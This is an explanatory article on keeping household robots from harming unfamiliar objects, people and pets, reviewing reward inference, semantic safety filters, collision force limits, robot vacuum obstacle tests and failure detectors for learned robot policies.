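Suppose the designers' test homes had toys but no hearing aids. The robot finds a hearing aid, a small plastic object, and considers three possible values for putting it in the toy basket: +1 with a probability of 90%, 0 with 5% and −10 with 5%. The average is 0.4, so a robot that plans on averages puts it in the basket. A robot that plans for the worst case, −10, leaves it on the floor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reject averaging because it reduces the range of possible values to a single reward and so discards the robot's uncertainty.

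A robot that plans for the worst case needs a reference point, because rewards are only relative. The researchers got their best results by using the typical contents of a route in the design environment. Taking the worst case separately at each step also worked better than taking it once for the whole route, because a small sample of possible rewards rarely contains one that is pessimistic about everything.

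They tested the method on simulated maps. The design map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, but lava covered 5% of the test map. The robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a direct indicator for each kind of terrain. In a harder version, it had only 50 raw measurements per square and no indicator for lava. It still avoided the lava when Alice had defined her reward on those measurements.

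Results were much worse when Alice first trained a classifier to sort every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava, so it sometimes labelled lava as the target. A modular household robot can fail in the same way. If its object recogniser labels the hearing aid a toy, the planner receives a familiar label and nothing that would trigger caution. The recogniser has to pass on its uncertainty along with the label so that the planner can use it.

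Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and would walk past a pot of gold. This is a serious limitation in a home. The toys, towels and bedding in Figure's trials were all absent from the training data, so a robot that avoided everything new would have tidied none of them. Hadfield-Menell's team expected that the key to doing better would be asking the designer follow-up questions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) builds on their work and describes several ways to calculate a cautious policy, but a cautious robot still keeps away from whatever it can't value.

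Krakovna and colleagues object that inverse reward design assumes the written reward is reliable in the environment it was written for. Suppose a hearing aid lay on the floor of the designers' test home, and their reward sent the robot over it. The method would count the robot's path as evidence that the designers didn't mind.

### Reading preferences from the room

Shah and colleagues look for evidence in the home itself. People arrange the rooms they live in to suit themselves, so a room's condition reflects what they care about. If a fragile vase has survived in the middle of a busy room, the residents have probably taken care to walk around it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) illustrates the same idea with a pristine carpet beside a paved path. People must have been avoiding the carpet, so the robot should too.

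The robot sees the room only as it is now, $s_0$, and has to imagine how it got that way. For each possible set of preferences $\theta$, it adds up the probability of every history that ends in the present room:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \to s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta).$$

Here $\tau$ is one such history of past states and actions leading up to $s_0$. The robot picks the preferences that make the room's current state most likely and adds them to the reward its designers wrote, with a weight that sets how much each counts.

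In gridworlds, this robot did several things that robots with side-effect penalties had not done. It put a battery in the toy train because one battery was already missing and the train was running, which suggested that the owner used batteries to run it. It also picked apples without being told to, after finding some in a basket. Shah and colleagues say it isn't clear that people would want this, because a robot that infers jobs from the room may do those instead of the one it was asked to do.

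The robot broke the vase on the way to its goal when the vase stood far from anywhere the owner would have walked. Nobody had had a chance to break it, so its survival was no evidence that anyone cared about it. The robot did better when it knew less about where the owner had started, because it then considered more possible journeys, including some that passed the vase. In a real home, the method should work best for things in people's way and worst for ornaments on a high shelf, which a robot's arm can easily reach.

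Accidents are a harder problem. The hearing aid is on the floor because someone dropped it, and the toys are there because a toddler was playing. If the robot assumes that everything in the room is the way its owners want it, it could conclude that the family likes toys on the carpet. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred preferences usually favour leaving things as they are, which conflicts with a request to change them. They add the inferred preferences and the request together, but suggest that the robot might do better to tell the owner about the conflict.

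They also gave the robot a hand-made list of relevant features and full knowledge of how its small world worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned models, which removed the need to enumerate every possible past. In a physics simulator, the system reproduced a specific skill after seeing a single state from someone performing it. Copying one simulated skill is much easier, though, than working out what a family cares about from the state of its living room.

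### Rules drawn from what things are

Engineers can learn about hearing aids more directly from models trained on web text and images. They can ask a language model what could go wrong with a hearing aid and turn the answer into a constraint.

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety filter, which checks a proposed action and changes it if it would break a constraint. The system first makes a three-dimensional map of the scene and labels the objects in it. It then queries a language model about each object, given what the robot is holding. If the robot is holding a cup of water and there is a laptop on the table, for example, the model returns three constraints: the cup shouldn't pass above the laptop, the robot should take care near the laptop, and the cup should stay upright.

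The filter then looks for the permitted motion closest to the one the robot was about to make:

$$u_{\text{cert}} = \arg\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{cmd}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(q,u) \ge -\alpha(h(q)).$$

Here $u_{\text{cmd}}$ is the proposed motion, $q$ is the position of the robot's joints, and $h$ is a control barrier function, which is positive in the permitted region and zero at its edge. The condition limits how fast the robot can approach the edge, and the limit tightens as the robot gets closer. In one demonstration, the researchers used $\alpha = \tfrac14 h^2$ instead of $h^2$ for extra care, which cut the permitted speed of approach to a quarter.

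Brunke and colleagues discourage tilting the cup by adding a penalty to the quantity the filter minimises, rather than set a strict limit that could leave the filter with no permitted motion. The filter can therefore allow some tilt to satisfy its other rules. A maker who promises that the robot will never tip a hot drink would need something stricter.

In the main test, people steered a robot arm through 40 trajectories for each method. When the arm carried water near some books, it broke at least one constraint 70% of the time with no filter and 65% of the time with a filter that only prevented collisions. With the semantic filter, it broke none in this or any other combination of object and scene. The filter also worked with learned policies in a real kitchen, where it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove. It didn't slow people down either.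 In a bottle-moving task, they completed 132 runs an hour with the filter and 120 without.

Zero violations is less impressive than it looks, because Brunke and colleagues counted only violations of constraints their own system had generated. If the language model had not listed water as a danger to books, soaking the books wouldn't have counted. They checked the model separately on more than 50 constraints, and it found 99% of those it should have. Only 60% of the constraints it generated were correct, so the filter would also block many harmless actions. They had adjusted the prompt until the model did well enough on this dataset, so performance in a new home could be lower.

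The labels are a bigger worry for unlisted objects, because the system gives each object the closest match from a fixed list of categories and can't report that nothing fits. A hearing aid would get the label of whatever it most resembles, and the language model would then give sensible advice about the wrong object. The test scenes were also static apart from what the robot moved, and the system would map a cat under a blanket as a blanket.

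Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, let the robot write its rules as it goes. In their system, CORE, a vision-language model looks through the robot's camera and names areas to use or avoid, such as "on the floor" or "around the wet floor sign". Another model finds those areas in the image, and the system projects them onto a floor grid. For each cell it estimates

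$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

where the two counts are the number of times the camera has placed a safe or an unsafe point in that cell. A filter like Brunke and colleagues' then keeps the robot to the safe cells.

In half of the 60 simulated runs, the robot's goal lay somewhere it shouldn't go, such as behind a line of cones. When a language model wrote the safety rules before the robot set out, the robot stayed safe in about 17% of these runs, compared with 93% when CORE wrote them on the spot. Both versions had the same general safety instructions, so most of the improvement probably came from looking at the actual scene.

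The researchers then ran 30 laboratory trials with Spot, a four-legged robot. CORE succeeded in 86.6% of them and did equally well on tasks it should complete and tasks it should prevent. A filter that only avoided obstacles completed every safe task but prevented none of the unsafe ones, because a robot can walk between two cones without touching either.

CORE failed four of the 30 trials. In one, the vision-language model was too strict and blocked a safe route. In the others, the system put a boundary in the wrong place or misidentified what it saw. The robot never crossed a correctly placed boundary. Tsai and colleagues conclude that even a reliable filter can't guard against a relationship its rules don't capture, such as the lamp cord caught around the pitcher.

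CORE is also slow. Its vision-language model took about 4.1 seconds to produce each set of rules on a powerful graphics processor. In that time, a robot moving at half a metre a second travels about two metres, and a running toddler can cross the room. Some failures in simulation occurred because the model detected a hazard only after the robot had reached it. A smaller model took 2.2 seconds, but correctly identified unsafe areas in 67% of test images, compared with 85% for the larger model.

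Ravichandran and colleagues also calculated a guarantee that 90% of trajectories would be safe, if their estimate of how often the system detects hazards is accurate. For a household robot that makes 20 trips a day, a guarantee at that level would still allow an average of two unsafe ones. Not every unsafe trip would hurt someone, but families would be unlikely to accept the system as their only protection. It is more useful as an extra layer that catches hazards the designers forgot.

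### Counting the harm a failure would do

All of these methods try to make the robot choose well. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, assume that it will sometimes drop things or collapse whatever it chooses, and plan so that a failure does less damage. A robot carrying hot water along a hallway, for instance, should hold the bottle on the side away from a person. Their planner looks for the sequence of robot states $x_1,\dots,x_T$ that minimises

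$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[V(x_t,x_{t-1}) + w\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}(x_t)\,S_{ij}\Big].$$

$V$ is the cost of moving from one state to the next. The index $j$ runs over the parts of the robot that can do harm (its body, the object it carries and anything inside that object). The index $i$ runs over the people, animals and things around the robot. $P_{ij}(x_t)$ is the probability that part $j$ harms $i$ if a failure happens in state $x_t$, $S_{ij}$ is the severity of that harm, and $w$ is the weight given to harm relative to the cost of moving.

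In an invented example with $w = 1$, the robot can carry tea along two routes. Route A is short but passes close to a child. Route B is longer and keeps away from the child, but a dog that isn't on the robot's list is lying beside the route.

| | Travel cost | Risk to child | Total the robot calculates | Risk to dog | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 0.30 × 100 = 30 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
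| Route B | 16 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 21 | 0.40 × 50 = 20 | 41 |

The robot takes route B, which scores much higher than route A when the dog is left out. With the dog included, route A scores one point higher, so the robot made the wrong choice by its own standard.

Adding the dog to the list is not enough, because someone also has to choose its severity. If that were 45 instead of 50, route B would have been the right choice. The choice also depends on $w$. At a severity of 50, route B still does less expected harm in total, 25 against 30, and loses only because it is longer, so it becomes the better route once $w$ exceeds 1.2. Reasonable people could disagree about these numbers, but if the dog is missing from the list, the robot values it at zero and nobody has a chance to object.

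The 0.30 in the formula is the chance that a failure on route A would hurt the child, and it doesn't account for how often failures happen. If the robot drops its load on one trip in a thousand, the chance of hurting the child on any one trip along route A is 0.0003. Nguyen and colleagues leave out the failure rate on purpose because they treat failures as inevitable and undetectable. As a result, a robot that drops something every day and one that does so once a year would choose the same routes, unless an engineer adjusts $w$.

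They tested the formula on a simulated robot arm in their simulator, FailBench. The arm carried an object across a table along one of four paths, passing over other objects with severities of 10 or 2. They ran each path 60 times with a 25% chance of a drop and measured the average harm.

| Path | Motion cost | Predicted harm | Total | Harm observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
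| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The formula correctly predicted which path was safest and which was most dangerous. But with $w = 1$, it would select path 2, the most dangerous, because that path is short. Path 3 had a total penalty only 0.012 higher and did a fourteenth of the harm. Raising $w$ to 1.2 would have been enough to select path 3. The observed figures are rough because each path had only about 15 drops, but they are a good reason to test several values of $w$ before trusting one.

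The harm estimates are also crude. The method draws a box around each object and measures how much the boxes overlap when seen from above. A mug of tea that falls beside a child overlaps nothing, so the estimated probability of harm is zero even if the tea splashes the child's legs. The experiment involved only solid objects falling on other objects, with nobody moving below.

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the robot knows every object around it, which they recognise is rarely true. They suggest using vision-language models to estimate how fragile or important an unfamiliar object is. A maker could also borrow some of the caution of inverse reward design and give a high default severity to anything the robot detects but can't identify. If the dog had shown up as an unidentified object with a severity of 50, the robot would have chosen route A. It would also detour around heaps of laundry,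 but most families would probably tolerate short detours. The default would make no difference if the dog were behind the sofa, where no sensor could detect it. How badly the dog got hurt would then depend on the robot's speed, how hard it pushed and what it was carrying.

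## Limiting harm without recognising the object

A light, slow, soft and weak robot might not hurt a dog behind the sofa even if it hasn't detected the dog. These properties don't depend on a camera, a label or a designer having thought of dogs. But they limit what the robot can do, since a robot too weak to hurt a cat may also be too weak to lift a laundry basket.

The simplest measure of how much damage a moving robot could do is its kinetic energy, $\tfrac12 mv^2$. A 4 kg vacuum travelling at 0.3 metres a second has 0.18 joules, about what a 1 kg bag of sugar gains by falling two centimetres. A 30 kg humanoid walking at 1 metre a second has 15 joules, about what the same bag gains by falling a metre and a half. The humanoid is 7.5 times as heavy as the vacuum but has 83 times the energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. If the humanoid slowed to the vacuum's speed, it would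 have 1.35 joules.

### What kinetic energy leaves out

A robot's fingers closing slowly on a blanket have almost no kinetic energy, only 0.00004 joules if they weigh 0.2 kg and move at two centimetres a second. But if a cat is inside the blanket, the motor can keep squeezing it at full force.

Kinetic energy can also mislead in a plain collision. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the model behind the contact limits for industrial robots. It treats the robot and the body part it hits as two masses, $m_R$ and $m_H$, with a spring of stiffness $k$ between them to represent the flesh. When the spring is at its tightest, it has absorbed

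$$\Delta K = \frac12\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R+m_H}\,v^2,$$

where $v$ is the speed at which they meet. The rest of the robot's energy is still in the motion of the two masses. Suppose the 30 kg humanoid, moving as one rigid block at 1 metre a second, hits a child's head weighing 2.7 kg. If the head is free to move, the flesh absorbs about 1.2 joules. If the head is against a wall, $m_H$ is in effect infinite and the flesh has to absorb all 15.

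A spring pressed with force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$, so the highest speed that keeps the force below a tolerable $F_{\max}$ is

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R}+\frac{1}{m_H}}.$$

In the example, the wall cuts the permitted speed by more than two thirds. Zanella and colleagues point out that the industrial rules don't account for trapping in this calculation, and recommend the stricter limit wherever a person might be unable to recoil, which in a living room full of walls and sofas is almost everywhere.

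The harm also depends on the shape of the contact. A needle can do much more damage than a foam ball delivering the same energy, because the needle concentrates it on a tiny area. In this model, doubling the contact area from one square centimetre to two doubles the permitted speed. A robot with well-rounded hands loses that advantage when it picks up a pointed object such as a fork.

The industrial approximation of $m_R$ adds the load to half the mass of the robot's moving parts, so an arm with 6 kg of moving parts counts as 3 kg when empty and 5 kg when it carries a 2 kg pan. The true value depends on the arm's pose and the direction of impact, and Zanella and colleagues warn that the approximation can be either too lax or too cautious. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) concludes that any guarantee based on force limits is no more reliable than the contact and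 injury models behind it.

### Limits for adults, children and pets

The industrial limits are based largely on research at the University of Mainz, where 100 healthy adults reported when slow pressure on 29 parts of the body began to hurt. For impacts shorter than half a second, the rules allow at least twice as much force. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains that this method was once a supplementary specification and is now a mandatory part of the standard ISO 10218-2:2025.

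*Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) cites a limit of 140 newtons from that standard for slow, sustained contact, which is about the weight of a 14 kg object. The researchers drove a robot into a measuring device 60 times at 0.4 metres a second and recorded an average of 98 newtons, with a standard deviation of 44. They attribute much of the spread to the device and the timing of the stop command, but the variation is still a good reason to distrust a safety claim based on a single measured collision.

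ISO (2025) excludes places where "the public, all ages or non-working adults have access" from its industrial standard. When a maker advertises a home robot as meeting industrial force limits, it is citing limits for workplaces where toddlers aren't allowed. Pain usually begins well before injury, so the limits are probably cautious for healthy adults, but toddlers and frail people may not have the same margin.

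The best evidence on children comes from crash tests. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a mobility robot into a 15 kg child dummy and an adult dummy. The robot weighed 60 kg alone and 133 kg with a passenger.

At 3.1 metres a second, the heavier version gave the child a 14% risk of serious head injury and a 51% risk of serious chest injury. At 1.5 metres a second and below, there was no significant risk of either. However, the head injury risk was measured with an index from the car industry, which is poorly suited to collisions with robots according to earlier work cited in *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (2015). The dummy also couldn't show internal head injuries.

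Paez-Granados and Billard also simulated other masses and speeds. Above 20 kg, making the robot heavier hardly changed the risk to a child's head. The two-mass formula shows the same pattern: if the head weighs 2.7 kg and is free to move, a 200 kg robot delivers only 12% more energy to the flesh than a 20 kg one. Being lighter than a delivery robot therefore reduces the risk only a little for a home humanoid, but considerably for a 4 kg vacuum.

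The simulation predicted a 5% risk of skull fracture when a child aged 3 to 12 and a robot collided at 1.41 metres a second. It also predicted concussion in children under 18 kg at 0.15 metres a second, half the speed of the vacuum. The concussion result is hard to believe, since toddlers walk into table legs much faster than that, usually without concussion.

For adults, the shin was most at risk. Even at 1 metre a second, the 133 kg robot gave the adult dummy a 7.7% chance of a fractured tibia. The researchers cite multipliers of 1.68 for men over 70 and 1.89 for women over 70, which would raise that risk to roughly 13% and 15%. They were more worried about falls after the collision. In 7 of 14 trials with the child dummy, hitting the concrete floor would probably have caused a serious head injury, and slowing the robot didn't reliably prevent this. Carpet would help, but a frail person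 can still break a hip falling on it after a nudge that meets every force limit.

None of this research measured pets. The two-mass model suggests that a cat free to move will mostly get pushed aside and that a cat pinned against a skirting board won't, but it doesn't give a value of $F_{\max}$ for a cat. A maker would have to get that value from veterinary evidence or set the robot's force so low that the exact value hardly matters, which may be possible for a vacuum but not for a robot that carries shopping.

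### Padding, bumpers and energy budgets

A toddler who runs at 1.5 metres a second into a stopped robot still hits it faster than the 1.41 metres a second used in the simulation. Padding can help where slowing the robot can't. In the same simulation, a rubber cover reduced the peak acceleration of the head by up to 82%, while the injury level was 15% worse with a carbon-fibre shell than with a nylon one.

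*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports that passive padding on an industrial arm absorbed the start of a collision, so the robot's own sensors detected it later. A skin with built-in sensors could stop the robot sooner, but a strict stop sometimes left the arm clamped against what it had hit because the joints couldn't bounce back.

A bumper also takes time to detect a collision. In *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017), three types of bumper took 45, 85 and 95 milliseconds. A robot moving at 1 metre a second travels between 4.5 and 9.5 centimetres in that time, before it begins to brake. At a robot vacuum's speed the distance is under three centimetres, which is one reason it has been acceptable for vacuums to detect furniture by bumping into it.

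Engineers can limit energy in software too. Zanella and colleagues describe the virtual energy tank, a running budget for the energy that the controller may put into the robot's movements. When the budget runs out, the controller can't add any more, whether the arm is pushing on a cat, a vase or a jammed drawer. The tank has no effect if designers set the starting budget so high that it never runs out. Even a modest budget can be dangerous if the robot uses it all at once, so researchers also limit power, the rate at which energy flows. Neither limit stops hot tea from pouring out of a gently tilted mug. They also offer little protection when a balancing robot falls over, because most of the energy then comes from gravity.

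### Sensors and maps that need no labels

Other protections keep the robot away from things without identifying them. *The Best Robot Vacuum Obstacle Avoidance in 2026* (Vacuum Wars) and *Our Robot Vacuum Tests* (Lanctot, 2025) describe many of the sensors and some of the gaps below.

| Protection | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bumper | A heavy object pushes it in and triggers a switch | Socks, cables, liquids and anything light enough to push along |
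| Cliff sensor | It points down and detects when the floor drops away | Everything lying on the floor |
| Laser scanner on top | It measures distances several inches above the floor | Anything lower, and often glass |
| Front depth sensor | It measures the shape of what is ahead | Thin cables, flat fabric, puddles, and some dark or shiny things |
| Map that treats unseen space as blocked | The robot enters only space it has checked | Whatever arrives after the check |
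| Keep-out zone | The owner marks an area on the map | Hazards anywhere else, including ones that walk |

The map usually divides the home into small cells and marks each one free, occupied or unknown. A cautious planner treats unknown cells as occupied and makes sure the robot can stop before it reaches one:

$$v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d.$$

Here $t_r$ is the reaction time, $a$ the braking rate and $d$ the distance to the nearest unknown cell ahead. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, a robot with half a metre of clear floor can travel at up to 0.74 metres per second. If a sofa hides everything beyond the next 10 centimetres, the robot has to slow to 0.24 metres per second. At that speed it can stop before hitting a dog asleep behind the sofa, but it needs a larger margin in case the dog runs out.

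Treating unseen space as blocked works better for robots that only drive around than for robots that handle objects. A vacuum that detects a mound of blanket can drive around it, which keeps a cat inside safe even if the robot never detects the cat. A robot told to fold the blanket has to reach into space it hasn't seen. It can't refuse for that reason alone, because the inside of every cushion, bag and laundry pile is also unseen, and it would never be able to pick any of them up. It could lift one edge of the blanket and look first. If it doesn't, the cat's safety depends on the robot's grip being too weak to hurt it.

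Keep-out zones let an owner protect something without explaining to the robot what it is. A zone around an aquarium works even if the robot cannot recognise a fish. But the zone protects a place rather than an object, so it does not protect a hearing aid that someone drops elsewhere. It also fails if the robot misjudges its own position.

### Teaching a vacuum about pet waste

Most of these protections don't work on dog mess. It is too soft to push in a bumper and too low for a laser on top of the robot to detect, and a vacuum that drives through it spreads it around the house. According to Apartment Therapy's *Good News*, iRobot, which makes the Roomba, first tried pressure and odour sensors, then turned to image recognition when those didn't work.

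The result was the j7+, which went on sale in 2021 with a camera at the front. Training it to recognise pet waste, a single addition to its list of objects, took a lot of work. iRobot made "many, many thousands" of Play-Doh models, its chief executive Colin Angle said in remarks carried by Popular Science's *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop*. Employees also photographed their own pets' waste from different angles. Futurism's *Poop Patrol*, quoting Ars Technica, puts the collection at hundreds of thousands of images of real, fake and simulated dog and cat waste.

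According to Consumer Reports' *Roomba j7+*, the robot it tested could recognise only cords, headphones, shoes, socks and pet waste. The robot can also photograph an obstacle and send the picture to the owner, who decides whether to create a keep-out zone. Popular Science reported at the launch that the robot would do this for anything unfamiliar. Consumer Reports found that it photographed only the listed items, and only after it had made a map and completed a cleaning run with obstacle detection switched on. If Consumer Reports is right, the robot would never have sent its owner a photo of a hearing aid, because hearing aids were not on the list.

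iRobot backed the feature with a promise to replace a robot soiled because it failed to avoid pet waste. The terms in iRobot's *Introducing our promise to you & your pets* cover solid cat or dog waste for one year after purchase, or six months for a refurbished robot. Diarrhoea doesn't count, and neither does anything a rabbit leaves behind. The owner must keep obstacle detection switched on. iRobot also tells owners to clear the floor before a mapping run, because detection is off while the robot maps the home, which is when everything in it is new.

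These terms are narrow, but they give an unusually accurate picture of what iRobot trained the robot to do. The company chose one hazard, collected evidence about it and accepted a cost if the robot failed, although the promise covers only the robot and not damage to the carpet.

The Roomba j7+'s object recognition seems to work. Consumer Reports didn't test it, but *iRobot Roomba j7+ Robot Vacuum Review* (2021), which the testing site RTINGS updated in 2025, found that the robot consistently identified and avoided fake pet waste, though it still bumped into tasselled rugs fairly often.

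Newer vacuums have much longer lists of objects to recognise, and two of the top models in the 2026 Vacuum Wars ranking are advertised as recognising more than 300. In Vacuum Wars' 2025 tests, most vacuums failed at least one of five obstacle tests, but the Roborock Saros 10R passed them all. The 2026 course has 24 objects, including cords, shoes, toys, fabric and simulated pet waste. The Eufy Omni S2 avoided all 24, four other models in the top five avoided 23, and the Dreame X60 Max Ultra Complete avoided 22.

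Techwalla's *How Robot Vacuums Are Tested* summarises much worse results from CNET's laboratory. CNET tested 24 models on six obstacles: a lamp cord, a pet toy, a sock and three placements of fake waste. Seven models avoided none of them, including one whose maker advertised "perfect obstacle avoidance". The best models avoided five, but one of these models still got fake waste wrapped around its wheel.

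The two sets of results are compatible, because Vacuum Wars' ranking shows the best performers and CNET's batch included many poor ones. A buyer can't infer from the best vacuums that the problem is solved for vacuums in general.

Even the top-scoring robots can still hit objects. A robot that hits one such object in 24, and meets five a day, will hit about 76 a year. If each object were an independent trial, a robot that hits one in ten would still have an 8% chance of completing a 24-object course without hitting anything. The course also contains the kinds of things that makers train their vacuums to avoid, such as cords and socks, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a robot will avoid something unfamiliar, such as a hearing aid.

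### Avoiding too much and too little

A robot vacuum can avoid every object by keeping well away from all of them, but then it doesn't clean much. Suppose ten round toys, each 10 centimetres across, are scattered on the floor. If the robot leaves a 2-centimetre margin around each toy, it misses less than 0.1 square metres of floor in total. With a 15-centimetre margin, it misses about 1.2 square metres, and the dirt near the toys is probably what the owner wanted it to pick up.

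Products make this trade-off differently. RTINGS found that the j7+ gave many obstacles so much room that it left some floor uncleaned. The eufy E20, which uses a laser, cleaned much closer but occasionally hit things or got stuck. In CNET's tests, the strongest cleaners tended to avoid the fewest obstacles. Adrian Dunkley, an AI researcher quoted by CNET, said that strong cleaning needs speed and close contact with the floor, while avoidance needs slower movement and frequent sensor checks. There were exceptions, such as a Dreame model that avoided four of six obstacles and still picked up more than most, so poor engineering may explain some of the trade-off.

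Recognition helps because the harm from each of the two errors, hitting an object and leaving dirt near it, depends on the object. Lanctot notes that a vacuum should give pet waste plenty of room but can go closer to shoes. Suppose leaving a patch of dirt causes the owner one unit of annoyance, nudging a shoe causes two, and driving through dog mess causes 500. The robot should then go around anything with more than a 1-in-500 chance of being dog mess. It can pass close to a probable shoe if the chance of contact is below one half.

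For a vacuum in a home with pets, avoiding everything except what it recognises as harmless is clearly better than avoiding only what it recognises as dangerous. With a list of dangerous objects, the robot drives over everything missing from the list. With a list of harmless ones, an omission only leaves some dirt around the object for the owner to sweep up. The cautious approach still fails if the robot confidently mistakes dog mess for a brown sock. Makers can reduce that risk with learned failure detectors, which estimate when a neural network's output is unreliable.

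## Measuring when a learned policy is unreliable

A robot probably shouldn't carry on as normal if its sensor data is unlike its training data, if its policy's choice of action is uncertain, or if the task is going wrong. Researchers have built detectors for all three and tend to call them all failure detectors, but in a home, one of these conditions can occur without the others.

| What happens | Is the input unusual? | Is the policy unsure? | Is the task going wrong? |
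|---|---|---|---|
| The robot picks up a toy from a carpet unlike any in its training data | Yes | No | No |
| It can pass a chair equally well on the left or the right | No | Yes | No |
| A familiar toy slips out of its fingers | No | No | Yes |
| It puts the hearing aid in the toy basket | Probably not | No | No, if the task is to clear the floor |

The last row is the worrying one because the robot may reach for the hearing aid as steadily as it would for a toy brick, and all three detectors could fail to trigger. Researchers call a policy confident when its outputs hardly vary, but those outputs can still be wrong.

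### How the detectors work

Novelty scores measure how unusual the input is. They usually work on features, the numbers inside the network after it has processed the camera images and the instruction. Engineers record the features from training data or successful runs, then measure how far the current ones are from those. One simple version sorts the recorded features into clusters and takes the distance to the nearest cluster's centre. The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how features vary together:

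$$D^2(f) = (f-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu).$$

Here $f$ is the current set of features, $\mu$ is their average in the recordings, and $\Sigma$ describes how much each feature varies and which ones rise and fall together. Suppose two features both average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same straight-line distance from the average, but $D^2$ is about 1 for the first and 20 for the second, because the features rarely move in opposite directions.

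Random network distillation scores how unusual an input is. Engineers take a network with random, fixed weights and train a second network to copy its outputs, using only features from successful runs. The second network copies less accurately when features are unfamiliar, so the size of its error serves as the score.

Other detectors measure whether the policy is unsure. Many vision-language-action models start from random noise and refine it into a plan for the next several movements, so different noise can give a different plan. If the model makes $K$ plans, each with $H$ steps of $d$ numbers, their disagreement is

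$$u = \frac{1}{Hd}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\operatorname{Var}_k\big[a^{(k)}_{h,j}\big],$$

where $a^{(k)}_{h,j}$ is number $j$ in step $h$ of plan $k$, and the variance is taken across the plans. A related score, action conditional entropy, measures how widely the planned hand positions scatter. Both can be high when the robot has two good ways around a chair.

A check that takes less computation compares plans the robot has already made. The robot might plan ten movements, carry out five and then plan again, so the last five movements of the old plan should roughly match the first five of the new one. If these movements repeatedly fail to match, something is probably wrong.

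Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, vary the policy's weights instead of its starting noise. They make four copies of the policy, add small random changes to some of each copy's weights, and give the original and the copies the same starting noise. The uncertainty score is the disagreement among the five plans, and the robot carries out only the original's plan. If training has settled what to do in a situation, small changes to the weights shouldn't alter the plan much. Disagreement therefore suggests epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little training. The choice between two sides of a chair is closer to aleatoric uncertainty, which more training wouldn't remove.

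Engineers can also train a probe, a small extra network that uses the policy's features to predict failure. A probe can learn warning signs that simple distance measures miss. But training it requires recordings of the robot failing, and the probe may not detect kinds of failure missing from those recordings.

### Tests on real robot arms

Studies often compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of failures caught against the share of successes wrongly flagged, as the alarm threshold moves from high to low. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half:

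$$\text{AUROC} = P(U_{\text{fail}} > U_{\text{success}}) + \tfrac12\,P(U_{\text{fail}} = U_{\text{success}}).$$

A perfect detector scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to give successes the higher scores.

Lee and Har trained Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model on 50 demonstrations of an arm putting a green cup in a box, then ran it 50 times with a black cup that was new to it. It succeeded 30 times and failed 20, which gives 600 ways to pair a failed run with a successful one.

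| Detector | AUROC | Pairs in the right order, out of 600 | Average point of alarm in detected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | 0.948 | 569 | 60% of the way through |
| Changed weights (the new method) | 0.862 | 517 | 51% |
| Distance to nearest cluster | 0.822 | 493 | 51% |
| Variance of sampled plans | 0.803 | 482 | 48% |
| Entropy of sampled positions | 0.716 | 430 | 33% |

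The new method came second to a simpler novelty score. With only 20 failures, the standard error on a score like 0.862 is roughly 0.06, so another 50 runs might reverse the order. Lee and Har suggest that novelty worked well because the tests covered a single task in a fairly constrained setting, where an odd-looking scene was more likely to lead to failure.

A home is more like the 6,000 simulated runs, which varied the objects' positions, their appearance and the surroundings, than like a test with one arm and one cup. In those simulations, the new method averaged 0.866 and random network distillation averaged 0.736. The novelty score ranged from 0.968 on one set of tasks to 0.542 on another, because a robot often succeeds in a scene that looks unfamiliar.

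The new method needs no training, but the strength of its changes must be tuned. A strength of 0.6 worked best for π0.5 in simulation, while on the real arm even 0.3 lowered the AUROC to 0.400. Lee and Har chose 0.1 after trying several values on 30 other runs, ten of which had failed. A robot maker would therefore still have to record some failures, perhaps again for each new robot.

Moved objects caused the most trouble. On one simulated set, the policy succeeded 21% of the time. The new method scored 0.640 there, and both methods based on sampled plans scored below 0.5. Those low scores could come from a policy that repeats a memorised movement, because its plans would agree and all be wrong. In a run from another set, the robot picked up a bowl and put it where the plate had been during training. The changed-weights score crossed its threshold before that mistake, so this method can sometimes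 catch a robot that is acting from memory.

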